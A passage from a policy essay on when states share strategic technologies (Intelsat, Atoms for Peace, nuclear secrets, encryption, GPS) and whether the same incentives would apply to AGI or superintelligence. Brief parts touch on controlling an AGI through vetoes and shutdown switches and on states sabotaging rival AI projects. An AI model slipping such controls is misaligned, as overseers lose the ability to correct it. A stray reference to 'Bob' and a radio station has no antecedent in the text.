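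Members also gained some capacity to produce. They could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties, though only for the shared system, and the agreement excluded rocket launch technology. Washington had the most reason to keep that technology to itself, because a rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead. From 1965 the United States also had a policy against launching communications satellites that would compete with Intelsat. When France and Germany wanted to launch their own communications satellite in 1974, the United States agreed only on condition that they didn't use it commercially. Europe's own rocket, Ariane, first flew in 1979. Pelton traces it partly to Europeans' wish to sell launches to Intelsat, but their inability to launch their own satellites freely must have mattered at least as much.

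The Soviet Union was also invited, although Washington was not eager for it to accept. The State Department's legal adviser recommended holding talks in June 1964, once negotiations with Europe had gone far enough for the risks of Soviet participation to be "minimal". At the talks, Soviet officials complained that basing votes on telephone traffic guaranteed American control. The Soviet Union stayed out and later set up a rival, Intersputnik, which remained small.

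### Why the United States accepted losing its majority

Under the interim agreement, the United States had to call a conference to negotiate permanent terms. American officials expected to get less favorable terms the second time. Their position paper of February 1964 said that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years", and that the United States might have to make promises about the future in exchange for Comsat running the system at first. They were willing to make those promises because the early decisions mattered most to them. They wanted a working system quickly, before new Atlantic cables took the traffic, and they wanted satellites that poor countries could use. Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the globe by 1969.

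The permanent agreement, Intelsat (1971), took effect in February 1973. It limited any one member to 40 percent of the votes on the board, however much that member used the system. If the United States accounted for 50 percent of use and the board had 21 governors, it would cast 40 percent of the votes, and the other 20 governors would each gain half a percentage point.

A proposal passed if at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it, or if all but three governors did, regardless of their share of the votes. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could still prevent a two-thirds majority on its own. But 18 of the 21 governors could now overrule it, so it needed three allies to be sure of blocking a proposal. Comsat also lost its role as manager after a six-year transition. Members could build separate regional systems after a nonbinding consultation.

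The United States had some room to resist, since the 1964 rules remained in force until new ones replaced them. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, a briefing paper, records that the United States had proposed in 1967 to keep Comsat as manager, at least for the time being. Abbott Washburn led the American delegation for most of the 27 months of talks, and in Seavey's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985) he gives two reasons why Comsat and the government gave way. Membership had grown from 19 countries to 79 by the end of the talks, and the newcomers wanted an international organisation instead of an American one. American use of the system was also growing more slowly than everyone else's, so the American share would have shrunk anyway. He adds that Comsat's chairman still seemed to take the outcome as a personal defeat.

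Washburn probably makes the process sound smoother than it felt, but his main argument is convincing. The United States gave up control that it expected to become less valuable, after using its majority to get the system it wanted.

### Why Intelsat became a private company

Intelsat had to charge every customer the same price for the same kind of service. At first this helped poor countries, because revenue from busy routes across the Atlantic subsidized quiet ones elsewhere. But domestic and regional satellites began to compete with Intelsat, and in 1988 the first fibre-optic cable crossed the Atlantic. To keep its customers on the busy routes, Intelsat had to lower its prices, and the same-price rule meant lowering them for poor countries too, even where it had no competitors.

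Rich countries now had cheaper alternatives and saw less reason to support a body that kept prices low for others. With the Cold War over, the United States also had less need to win allies through telephone links. Congress passed a law in 2000 to speed up privatisation, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A small intergovernmental body remained to make sure the company kept serving countries that depended on it.

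### Intelsat as a model for AI

In Forethought's report, MacAskill and Hadshar recommend early Intelsat as a model if governments want a joint project to build AGI, though they don't argue that the world should have one. They consider Intelsat a useful addition to the models people usually cite, the wartime Manhattan Project and the European physics laboratory CERN. Under their proposal, a small group of allies would sign interim terms quickly, the United States would have most of the votes, and major decisions would need some allied support.

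History supports them fairly well. The founders of Intelsat reached agreement within two years of the American law, and the allies paid 39 percent of the initial costs. Washington also shared the satellites partly because they were strategically important, though one might expect that to be a reason not to share them.

MacAskill and Hadshar concede four differences. AGI could bring much larger economic benefits, and it would matter more to armed forces. Governments have played a smaller part in developing it than they did with satellites. The United States also depends more on its allies for AI, above all for Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chips. They think some of these differences would help a joint project and none would rule it out.

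The difference in government involvement may be smaller than they suggest. If Whalen is right that AT&T and Hughes developed most satellite technology, the US government has taken a largely private technology and put it under international ownership before. But it controlled the rockets, and it has no similar control over companies that own their own chips.

The military difference looks larger. The United States could share the satellites while keeping the rockets to itself and giving its forces a separate network. It's hard to see how an AGI could be divided this way, since the system that designs a vaccine might also plan a cyberattack. Forethought suggests limiting membership to the Five Eyes (the United States and the four English-speaking allies with which it shares intelligence) or giving full technical access only to a few founders. Either might work, but much of Intelsat's appeal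 was that almost any country could join and own part of it.

A commenter on the forum post of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* worried that sharing the project would make it nearly impossible to stop the technology from spreading. The reply was that members could share less than Intelsat's members did, for instance by each holding only an encrypted part of the model, and that countries inside the project would have less reason to build their own. This is a reasonable answer, but sharing less would also leave members with less capacity to produce the technology themselves than Intelsat's members had.

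The larger benefits could make a shared project easier or harder to sustain. MacAskill and Hadshar point out that a small fraction of an enormous gain is still enormous, so allies might accept a modest share. But a larger gain also gives the leader more reason to take over. If the project is worth 100 and the United States is due 52, the United States gains 48 by taking over. If the project is worth 10,000 and the shares are the same, the United States gains 4,800 and is more likely to accept the damage to its alliances.

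The allies' bargaining power might also be temporary. Intelsat was still useless without foreign ground stations after ten years. Allies could refuse to supply chips while the United States was building an AGI, but Forethought admits that this leverage could disappear once the country had enough chips or made its own. The finished system could then keep designing products and weapons without foreign help.

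The United States promised to renegotiate because it expected its advantage in satellites to shrink. With AI, a leader's advantage might grow if it used its systems to speed up its own research. Forethought notes that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. This probably matters more than any of the four differences Forethought lists.

The 2026 treaty proposal from Forethought also starts with interim terms. Members would agree on permanent ones within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. Intelsat's members could safely wait from 1964 to 1973 because nothing irreversible happened to telephone calls in that time. If superintelligence followed AGI within months, the renegotiation could come long after the leader had stopped needing its partners, and perhaps too late to change the system's goals. The partners would have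 to rely on the vetoes and shutdown switches in the interim terms for protection. In *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), Forethought says it doesn't currently plan to take most of this work further.

### The Atoms for Peace bargain

President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. American law had severely restricted sharing nuclear technology since 1946, even with Britain, but the Soviet Union and Britain had both built bombs anyway. Eisenhower suggested that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. A fuel bank on that scale never appeared. Instead, Congress changed the law in 1954 to let the United States make agreements with individual countries.

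Under a typical agreement, the United States supplied fuel for a small research reactor, helped pay for the reactor and trained people to run it. The other country promised not to use any of this for weapons or pass it on without permission, and it let inspectors check. Early agreements allowed it up to 6 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most easily, in fuel that was at most 20 percent uranium-235. This was too little and too dilute for a bomb, although the United States later supplied more concentrated fuel for some reactors.

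Washington's motives for Atoms for Peace resembled those behind Intelsat. It wanted to impress countries that hadn't taken sides in the Cold War, and American companies wanted to sell reactors before British and Soviet suppliers did. Many officials also expected nuclear knowledge to spread whatever they did, and preferred it to spread with conditions attached. The programme also improved the country's image while its nuclear stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

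The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which began work in 1957, gradually took over the inspections. Its inspectors audit the fuel. If a reactor has received 100 fuel rods and its records show 60 in the core and 40 in the storage pond, they count the rods to check. They also use seals and cameras to detect any rods that are moved between visits. They can't physically stop a government from taking the fuel, but they can raise the alarm before it has time to build a bomb.

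Used fuel matters because a running reactor turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. A reactor that runs on natural uranium makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. At that rate, a 1-megawatt research reactor running continuously would take more than 16 years to make 6 kg, about enough for a simple bomb. A 40-megawatt reactor running 60 percent of the time would make nearly 9 kg in a year.

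### What spread, and India's test in 1974

In August 1955 delegates from 73 countries met in Geneva for a UN conference on peaceful nuclear energy, where they heard about research that had been secret until recently. The United States and other countries released large amounts of technical information in this period, including methods for separating plutonium from used fuel. Thousands of foreign scientists trained in American laboratories and universities, including more than 1,000 from India by 1974.

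Canada agreed in 1956 to supply India with a 40-megawatt reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed. India promised both countries to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but neither had secured a right to inspect it. Indian engineers then built a plant to separate the reactor's plutonium, using a process the United States had made public.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that contained plutonium from CIRUS. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its word. The argument had some basis, since the United States had itself spent years studying nuclear explosions as a way to dig canals and harbours. But Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would regard any such test as a breach of their agreement.

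Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on stricter export conditions. In 1978 Congress required most countries that bought American reactors or fuel to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. The United States then stopped supplying fuel for an Indian power station, and France took over. The United States could not take back the plutonium India had already made or the training of the people who had made it.

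### Did Atoms for Peace speed the spread of nuclear weapons?

Critics say Atoms for Peace helped spread nuclear weapons, and India is their best example. India had capable physicists and an atomic energy commission before 1953, so it might well have built a bomb eventually without the CIRUS reactor, but it would probably have taken longer. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in his book *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced military threats. It's hard to be sure which caused which, because a government already considering a bomb has an extra reason to ask for a reactor.

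Another political scientist, Nicholas Miller, came to a different conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He argues that nuclear power makes a weapons programme technically easier but also draws attention to it and makes the country more vulnerable to sanctions. Taiwan and South Korea fit his argument. Both took steps towards a bomb in the 1970s, depended on the United States for protection and nuclear supplies, and backed down under American pressure.

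Defenders of Atoms for Peace also credit it with creating the inspection system. The IAEA grew out of Eisenhower's proposal, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 greatly expanded its work by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Inspectors can't take all the credit, because American alliances gave many countries less reason to want a bomb, and the IAEA missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War. But without inspections, governments would have had much more trouble telling a neighbour's power programme from a weapons programme.

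Both verdicts can be right, because most of the inspection came after the help. Canada promised India the CIRUS reactor before the IAEA existed, and India had already tested a nuclear device by the time suppliers insisted on inspecting everything.

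## Why some technologies were opened and others kept closed

GPS, the internet, high-yielding crops, communications satellites and civil reactors all reached foreigners on some terms. But a list of opened technologies can't show that states tend to open them, because it leaves out the ones kept closed. Suppose one country develops five strategic technologies and opens all five, while another develops 50 and opens five. The list would have five entries for each country, even though the second kept 90 percent of its technologies closed.

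Closed technologies are also easy to overlook. Some are secret, and hardly anyone outside the armed forces notices the absence of a service that was never offered. Congress has barred exports of the F-22 stealth fighter since the late 1990s, even to close allies, but few people would think to list it alongside GPS.

A fair comparison needs cases in which the state refused to open a technology, and nuclear weapons are the most important of these. Encryption software is useful because the US government restricted it for decades and then freed most of it within a few years, so we can look for what changed.

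### Nuclear secrets and Britain

Britain had a better claim to American nuclear secrets than any other country. In 1940 two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out that a moderate amount of uranium-235 would make a bomb. The following year Britain became the first state to decide to build one. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* recounts how Britain then wasted its lead. President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed no enthusiasm. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned that the first country able to enrich uranium could impose its will on all the others. He didn't want Britain to be at the mercy of another country, even a friendly one.

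Within a year the American atomic bomb project had become much larger than the British one, and now the Americans were reluctant to share. In August 1943 the two countries agreed to pool their work, and each promised not to use the bomb without the other's consent. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to continue full collaboration after the war, but Roosevelt told no one in his government.

The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 overrode these promises. Under the Act, passing on "restricted data", which included civilian as well as military information, could carry the death penalty. The original bill had allowed some exchange with other countries in a section titled "Dissemination of Information". While Congress was debating the bill, the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and the section's title became "Control of Information".

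Britain secretly began its own weapons programme in January 1947. "We could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly," said Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary. Britain tested its first bomb in October 1952.

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The Mutual Defense Agreement* says that the United States and Britain could not share nuclear information after the 1946 Act. Brown describes a partial exception, which came about because the United States was short of uranium and Britain had been receiving half of what was shipped from the Congo. After months of bargaining in 1947, the United States got more of the uranium and no longer needed British consent to use the bomb, while Britain got some technical information. Any small prospect of a joint programme ended in February 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a senior physicist in the British programme, was exposed as having passed bomb secrets to the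 Soviet Union.

The United States resumed full cooperation with Britain only in July 1958, under a mutual defense agreement. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, the previous October, leaving American leaders feeling vulnerable. Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb by then. According to the agreement's preamble, reproduced in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*, both countries had "made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". Britain therefore got the most help after it had shown that it could develop these weapons on its own. The agreement, last amended in July 2024, covers only the two countries.

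### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, two months before the Atomic Energy Act became law, the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly. Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed as a diplomat, presented the plan to the United Nations. An international agency would control every "dangerous" activity, from mining uranium to separating the material for bombs. Once the agency was working, the United States would scrap its nuclear arsenal.

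The Soviet Union wanted the reverse order, in which countries would first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then agree on controls. Each side asked the other to take the larger risk. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have stopped its own work and admitted inspectors while the United States still had bombs. If the United States had then refused to give them up, the Soviet Union would have had no bomb and no programme to build one. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

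A better sequence might not have helped, because Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. Americans were divided too. Brown describes people who thought the country had a secret it should keep no matter what, people who saw that the real barriers were industrial and temporary, and a range of opinion in between. By August 1947 the American diplomat George Kennan considered the talks worthless, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

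In the Baruch Plan, the United States proposed sharing control even of its most dangerous technology. But the plan let the United States keep its monopoly until the last stage, so nobody can know whether it would have followed through.

### Encryption stops being a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. After the Second World War, the US government classed it as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each export and had to name the customer. This did little harm while nearly all the customers were armed forces and governments. But by the 1990s, banks and ordinary computer users needed encryption too.

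Officials tried to separate civilian from military encryption by strength, much as one might separate hunting rifles from artillery by calibre. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain why this failed. A system good enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough to protect a top-secret message. (Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer company with an interest in looser rules, but this point is hard to dispute.)

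In 1992 the government agreed to approve some products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key is a string of 40 ones and zeros, so there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible keys. A personal computer of the time could try them all in roughly a month. Each extra bit doubles the time needed. A 56-bit key, the American standard for sensitive unclassified data since 1977, would have taken the same computer 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as long, or about 5,500 years. An intelligence agency with specialised machines could search far faster. By the late 1990s customers wanted 128 bits.

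The 40-bit limit left encryption too weak to protect business plans or personnel records, but even this encryption could have hindered American eavesdroppers if enough people had used it. Their equipment has a fraction of a second to select messages to record, and it can't do that if the messages are scrambled.

Published code made the controls harder to enforce. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP, an email encryption program with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that was easy to scan. The government didn't try to stop the book, which the First Amendment probably protected, so a foreigner could buy it, scan it and have the program.

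Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in California, sued for the right to publish encryption code electronically. He won in a federal appeals court in May 1999, but the court withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, other courts reached different conclusions, depending on whether they regarded code mainly as speech or as a working device.

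Foreigners could also buy encryption elsewhere. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. At least 167 used strong encryption, and on average the products were comparable in quality to American ones. The paper quotes a government advisory committee on Brokat, a German company that offered banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Brokat won half of the European internet banking market. Encryption brought in no more than a tenth of its revenue, so American companies were losing sales of other software as well.

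Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group, helped fund the survey, and a count of products is weak evidence of how many people bought them. Hoffman and colleagues also cite a 1996 government study which found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products might be less secure than labeled. So foreign competition was probably a growing threat but had not yet caused large losses.

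The US government relaxed its controls on encryption exports in stages. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's more flexible controls, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) records. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 the government dropped that condition. From January 2000, after a technical review, companies could sell encryption of any strength to non-government customers in all but a few countries. The European Union announced in June that it would remove most of its controls, and the United States matched the change in July.

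Foreign products only partly explain the change. In an order of November 1996, quoted in the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), President Clinton said that American exports could do harm even if similar foreign products were available. The order let officials disregard foreign competition when making licensing decisions, and the controls stayed fairly strict for nearly three years.

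By 1999 the controls on encryption had become politically harder to keep. A bill to free encryption passed five committees of the House of Representatives, although two of them made it much more restrictive. Diffie and Landau think the administration relaxed the rules itself to avoid losing control of them to Congress. Vice President Gore was also running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. Even the armed forces had a reason to give way, because they wanted to save money by buying commercial software and needed it to have good encryption. Foreign products and published code had added to the drawbacks of the controls, but companies and Congress had to pressure the government to take those drawbacks seriously.

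The government still reviewed many sales to foreign governments, banned exports to embargoed countries and required licences for codebreaking tools. In fiscal year 2000, it approved 842 of 1,094 licence applications, denied nine and returned the rest without a decision.

### What a state gains and loses

The same reasons for opening come up in several of these histories:

- A free or widely available service leaves less room for a rival. Pace and colleagues thought a competitor to GPS was unlikely unless the United States charged for the signal, ran the system badly or let its funding lapse. The history of Galileo suggests that they underestimated Europe's wish for independence.
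- If other countries build their equipment around the sponsor's design, it becomes the standard, and the sponsor has more influence over what comes next.
- Domestic companies sell receivers, reactors or software to the new users.
- The sponsor gets diplomatic credit, which mattered most during the Cold War.
- Some benefits return home, as they did when American farmers planted wheat descended from the Mexican varieties.
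- An extra user often costs little or nothing to serve, so even a modest gain can be worth having.

The state has to weigh these gains against the harm an adversary could do with the technology and the value of exclusivity, meaning what the state can do only because nobody else has the technology. Cherwell worried about exclusivity. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country that could threaten anyone with an atomic bomb, and it would have lost that advantage by sharing the bomb, even if the other country never used it.

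An opening can also be hard to reverse for political reasons. Pace and colleagues describe an argument for leaving Selective Availability on in peacetime: if the United States turned it off, civilians would come to depend on the accurate signal, and turning the error back on would be difficult even in a war.

### The comparison as an inequality

These considerations fit into a simple inequality. A state that weighs only its own interests opens a technology when:

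G > C + (1 − d) × H

Here G is what the state gains by opening, and C is the cost of supplying foreigners. H is the harm added by opening, including the loss of exclusivity, so it is small if rivals already have something similar. The state can prevent a fraction d of this harm, from 0 (none) to 1 (all), with denial measures such as jamming.

Invented numbers in arbitrary units can illustrate the decision whether to remove the deliberate error from the civil GPS signal. At first there is no differential correction and the military can't jam one region at a time. Removing the error would bring a gain of 40 and cost 1, but it would also add 100 in harm, none of which the military could prevent. The gain of 40 is less than the combined cost and harm of 101, so the error stays on.

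Once differential correction becomes common, adversaries can use it to get accurate positions even with the error on, so the added harm of removing the error falls to 50. Many civilians can use it too, so the gain falls to 30. The error still stays on, because 30 is less than 51.

Finally, the military develops regional denial that can prevent 80 percent of the harm. The right-hand side falls to 1 + 0.2 × 50 = 11, below 30, so the state removes the error.

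In this example, the decision depends on regional denial only because of the numbers chosen. If differential correction had cut the added harm to 25, the state would have removed the error without waiting for regional denial, since 30 is more than 26. Pace and colleagues came close to this view in 1995, when they wrote that the arguments for the error in peacetime were being "overtaken by events" as differential correction spread. Even so, they advised keeping the error until the Pentagon had shown that it could deny the signal in other ways.

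The inequality can be made to fit almost any decision by choosing the numbers afterwards. It is more useful when something measurable changes before the decision. For example, the Pentagon tested its ability to deny GPS signals in a chosen region before Clinton ended the deliberate error in the civilian signal.

It also treats the state as a single decision-maker. With GPS, the Pentagon paid for the satellites and worried about the harm, while companies and civilian agencies got most of the benefits. The outcome therefore depended partly on which agencies took part in the decision, and civilian agencies gained a formal say only in 1996. Denying access can also harm people it wasn't aimed at. Weeden points out that because the Pentagon wanted to be able to jam the civil signals, it had less reason to protect them from jamming by others.

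### The seven cases compared

| Technology | What the United States opened | What it kept | Could rivals substitute? | Could civil use be separated from military use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS | Free access, with the deliberate error removed in 2000 | The satellites, the encrypted signal and regional jamming | Yes, at great cost | Mostly, through separate signals |
| Root zone | Contractual oversight, which passed to ICANN | Legal jurisdiction over ICANN and Verisign | Technically yes, but a second root could split the internet | There was little military use |
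| Green Revolution crops | Seed, and so the capacity to produce | Influence through funding | Yes, by slow breeding of their own | There was no direct military use |
| Intelsat | Access, part-ownership and votes | A majority at first, and rocket technology | Only the Soviet Union at first, Europe later | Yes, through separate military satellites |
| Civil nuclear technology | Reactors, fuel and training, on conditions | Weapon designs and some rights of inspection | Yes, from other suppliers | Only partly, because reactors make plutonium |
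| Nuclear weapons | Almost nothing, except to Britain | Designs, materials and the arsenal | Yes, with a large national effort | No |
| Encryption | Most commercial products by 2000 | Review of some government sales, and limits on codebreaking tools | Yes, increasingly in the 1990s | No |

Some of these entries are judgement calls. For example, one could say that rivals had no real substitute for the root zone, because a root that nobody else uses is worth very little.

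Neither of the last two columns is enough to predict which technologies the United States opened. It kept its nuclear weapon designs secret even though other countries could build their own, at great cost. But it freed most encryption, although nobody could separate its civilian and military uses. This is probably because nuclear weapons can do far more damage. An adversary can destroy a city with one, whereas good encryption makes an adversary harder to spy on.

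### Self-interest

National self-interest, as the inequality describes it, explains GPS and encryption best. It also explains why the United States treated Britain differently in 1946 and 1958. Once Britain had its own hydrogen bomb, sharing designs with it gave away much less, and after Sputnik the United States had more to gain from a strong ally.

This explanation fits the crops less well, because a private foundation paid for much of the early work and the breeders mostly wanted to prevent famine. It also fits the root zone imperfectly. NTIA expected the transfer to weaken the case for UN control, but this gain was so hard to measure that opponents could conclude from the same facts that the United States was getting nothing.

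States also misjudge their interests. When Canada and the United States helped India with the CIRUS reactor, they underestimated the risk that India would use the reactor's plutonium in a bomb. The inequality can describe what the two governments believed, but they would probably have insisted on inspections if they had known India would do so.

### Public goods from a dominant state

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger gave a different explanation for why a powerful country might provide something for everyone. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long partly because Britain could no longer stabilise the world economy and the United States wasn't yet willing to. Other scholars developed this into hegemonic stability theory, the idea that an open and stable world economy depends on a dominant state. Such a state values that economy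 enough to support it alone, as Bob did with the radio station.

The open GPS signal fits the public-goods theory well. One country's use of it doesn't leave less for others, nobody can easily exclude a single country from it, and one dominant state paid for it. The theory fits the other cases less well because most of them weren't public goods. Intelsat could refuse to serve a country that didn't join, and two reactors can't use the same fuel rod at once.

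Critics have raised a similar objection to the original theory, which treated free trade as a public good, because a country can exclude others from free trade by putting a tariff on their goods. In *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, Gowa (2011) writes that the critics conclude that a dominant state isn't necessary for an open world economy and may even be bad for it. Gowa thinks they overstate their case.

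Dominance also can't explain which technologies a state opens. Diffie and Landau note that the United States had a little more than half of the world's economy just after the Second World War. It was at its most dominant when Congress made it a crime to share nuclear secrets with Britain. The United States was again far ahead of everyone else in the 1990s, yet it deliberately degraded the civil GPS signal for most of that decade. These cases don't refute Kindleberger, who was writing about the world economy and never claimed to explain weapons policy. But they suggest that a dominant state is able to be generous and won't necessarily choose to be.

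### Openness as leverage

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman are more suspicious of open systems. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they argue that global networks tend to form around a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can use it against others.

Hubs form because they are efficient. Linking 100 banks directly to one another would take 4,950 lines (100 × 99 ÷ 2), while linking them all to one central service takes only 100. New banks then join the same service because the others already use it, and it becomes very hard to leave.

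A state can use a network hub to watch the traffic that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, it needs legal authority over the hub and suitable institutions at home. They argue that the United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the service banks use to send each other payment messages. On the internet, they say, the United States could watch but lacked the domestic institutions to demand that a whole country be cut off.

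Some American officials hoped that GPS would make the world dependent on a system they controlled, but GPS is a poor way to put pressure on other countries. Receivers don't transmit anything, so the United States doesn't learn who is using the system, and it can cut off a single country only by jamming the signal from nearby. The nuclear fuel that the United States supplied to India's power station was a better means of pressure, until France took over the supply.

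Leverage explains the other cases less well. Farrell and Newman say their argument doesn't apply to commodities with many suppliers and no need for a network. Seed that farmers can save is even less suited to coercion. The United States gave up its formal authority over the root zone, an obvious hub, although it kept some legal power over the organisations that run it.

Encryption is the most interesting exception. Strong encryption makes it harder to read what passes through a hub, so the US government resisted it for years. Then European governments learned about Echelon, a network that the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries used to intercept communications, particularly those sent by satellite. Many Europeans suspected commercial spying. Diffie and Landau think this united European governments in wanting strong encryption, which made American controls harder to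 sustain. If they are right, using interception as a form of leverage helped to undermine it.

Farrell and Newman also say that businesses built most of these networks for profit, and that states found uses for them later. Their theory therefore explains what a state does with an open system better than it explains why the state opened it.

### How much seven cases can prove

Seven cases are too few to decide between these explanations. Whether a state opens a technology may depend on how harmful it is, whether rivals have a substitute, whether the users are allies or enemies, whether the state paid for it, whether the state could separate civilian from military use, and whether the Cold War was on. Even if each of these six factors had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them.

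The cases aren't independent. Intelsat and Atoms for Peace were both part of the contest with the Soviet Union. The Clinton administration freed most encryption in January 2000 and improved civil GPS that May, in an election year when it wanted the support of technology companies. The two decisions could be separate examples of states responding to incentives or a single example of an unusually receptive administration. All seven cases are also American, and a government in a country with weaker companies or courts might have faced less pressure to open anything.

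Changes over time within a single case are better evidence, because more of the other factors stay the same. In three cases, the United States shared more after it had less to lose by sharing. The Pentagon had tested blocking GPS in selected regions before it agreed to give everyone accurate GPS. Foreign companies were selling strong encryption before Washington let American companies sell it freely. Britain had its own hydrogen bomb before the United States resumed full nuclear cooperation with it.

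## Whether the same incentives would apply to superintelligence

With GPS, encryption and nuclear cooperation with Britain, the United States shared more once it had less to lose. Someone who hopes that a superintelligence would serve the whole world could build an argument on this record:

1. States opened strategic technologies to foreigners when certain conditions held.
2. Those conditions would also hold for superintelligence.
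3. So a nation that built one would probably open it.

"Open" here mainly means giving access, since that is what GPS users got and what AI companies sell today. The cases suggest five conditions:

- Rivals could build a substitute, as Europe did with Galileo.
- Extra users cost the sponsor little, as with GPS receivers.
- The sponsor could separate civil from military use, as the United States did by giving its forces their own communications satellites.
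- The sponsor needed foreigners, as Comsat needed a ground station at the other end of every call.
- The sponsor could limit or withdraw access, as the Pentagon could by jamming GPS in one region.

The first premise is already somewhat doubtful, because encryption and nuclear weapons don't fit these conditions neatly. Each condition makes a state more likely to open a technology, but none is decisive.

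The second premise is harder to judge because most of the conditions depend on how far ahead the builder is. A condition might hold for a builder with a lead of a few months but not for one with a decisive strategic advantage (a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals), or the reverse.

### Competition from substitutes

Rivals can build substitutes for today's AI. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American systems. A ministry in Jakarta that can't get an American model on acceptable terms can download a Chinese one and run it on its own computers. If the United States refused to serve the ministry, it would lose a customer and some influence but deny the ministry little.

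The US government seems to agree. The under secretary for international trade said that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies" (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, 2026). Groups of companies submitted 78 applications to the American AI Exports Program (International Trade Administration, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). The Commerce Department chose the first 33 on 16 November 2026.

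Each group had to offer a complete package of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. As Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, explains, American diplomats will present these packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The chosen companies get faster reviews of their exports and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, due to open on 30 November, lets companies apply for help with single deals. (The "SI" in the programme's new name is the government's loose term "Super Intelligence", not superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.)

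The motive resembles the hope that free GPS would discourage rival systems. In a 2025 report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis and colleagues listed this motive among several reasons a leading state might share AI. By sharing, a state could win markets from its competitors and gain partners who support its other policies, such as restrictions on selling chips to China. The administration reportedly plans to name about a dozen companies "national champions", partly to help them compete with Chinese rivals abroad (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump to name dozen AI firms as 'national champions'*).

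It's less clear how much the export programme changes. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned that the programme could end up "green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway". If they are right, the programme is better evidence that companies want foreign customers than that the American state has decided to share anything.

All of this depends on the rivals staying close. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how they might fall behind. Suppose a developer builds an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and runs 10,000 copies of it. Even if bottlenecks limited the overall speed-up to tenfold, the developer would make a decade of progress in a year.

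Suppose the nearest rival is six months behind when the leader's progress becomes ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader has made progress that would have taken 6 × 10 = 60 months at the old pace, so the rival's substitute is the equivalent of five years out of date. ChatGPT didn't exist five years before December 2026.

A gap that large would weaken the case for opening. The leader would gain less by spreading its system, because it would have no serious competitor to keep out of the market, and it would lose more, because it would be giving up something nobody else had. The United States was in roughly this position with the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, and it refused to share the designs even with Britain.

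Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that rivals would let anyone get so far ahead. They expect a state that sees another racing for dominance to sabotage the project. It might begin with spies and hackers who quietly spoil the model's training, and in the extreme it might fire missiles at the data centres. Burying the data centres would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones, and it wouldn't keep out hackers or disloyal staff. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each state holds back because it expects the others to wreck any attempt at a monopoly.

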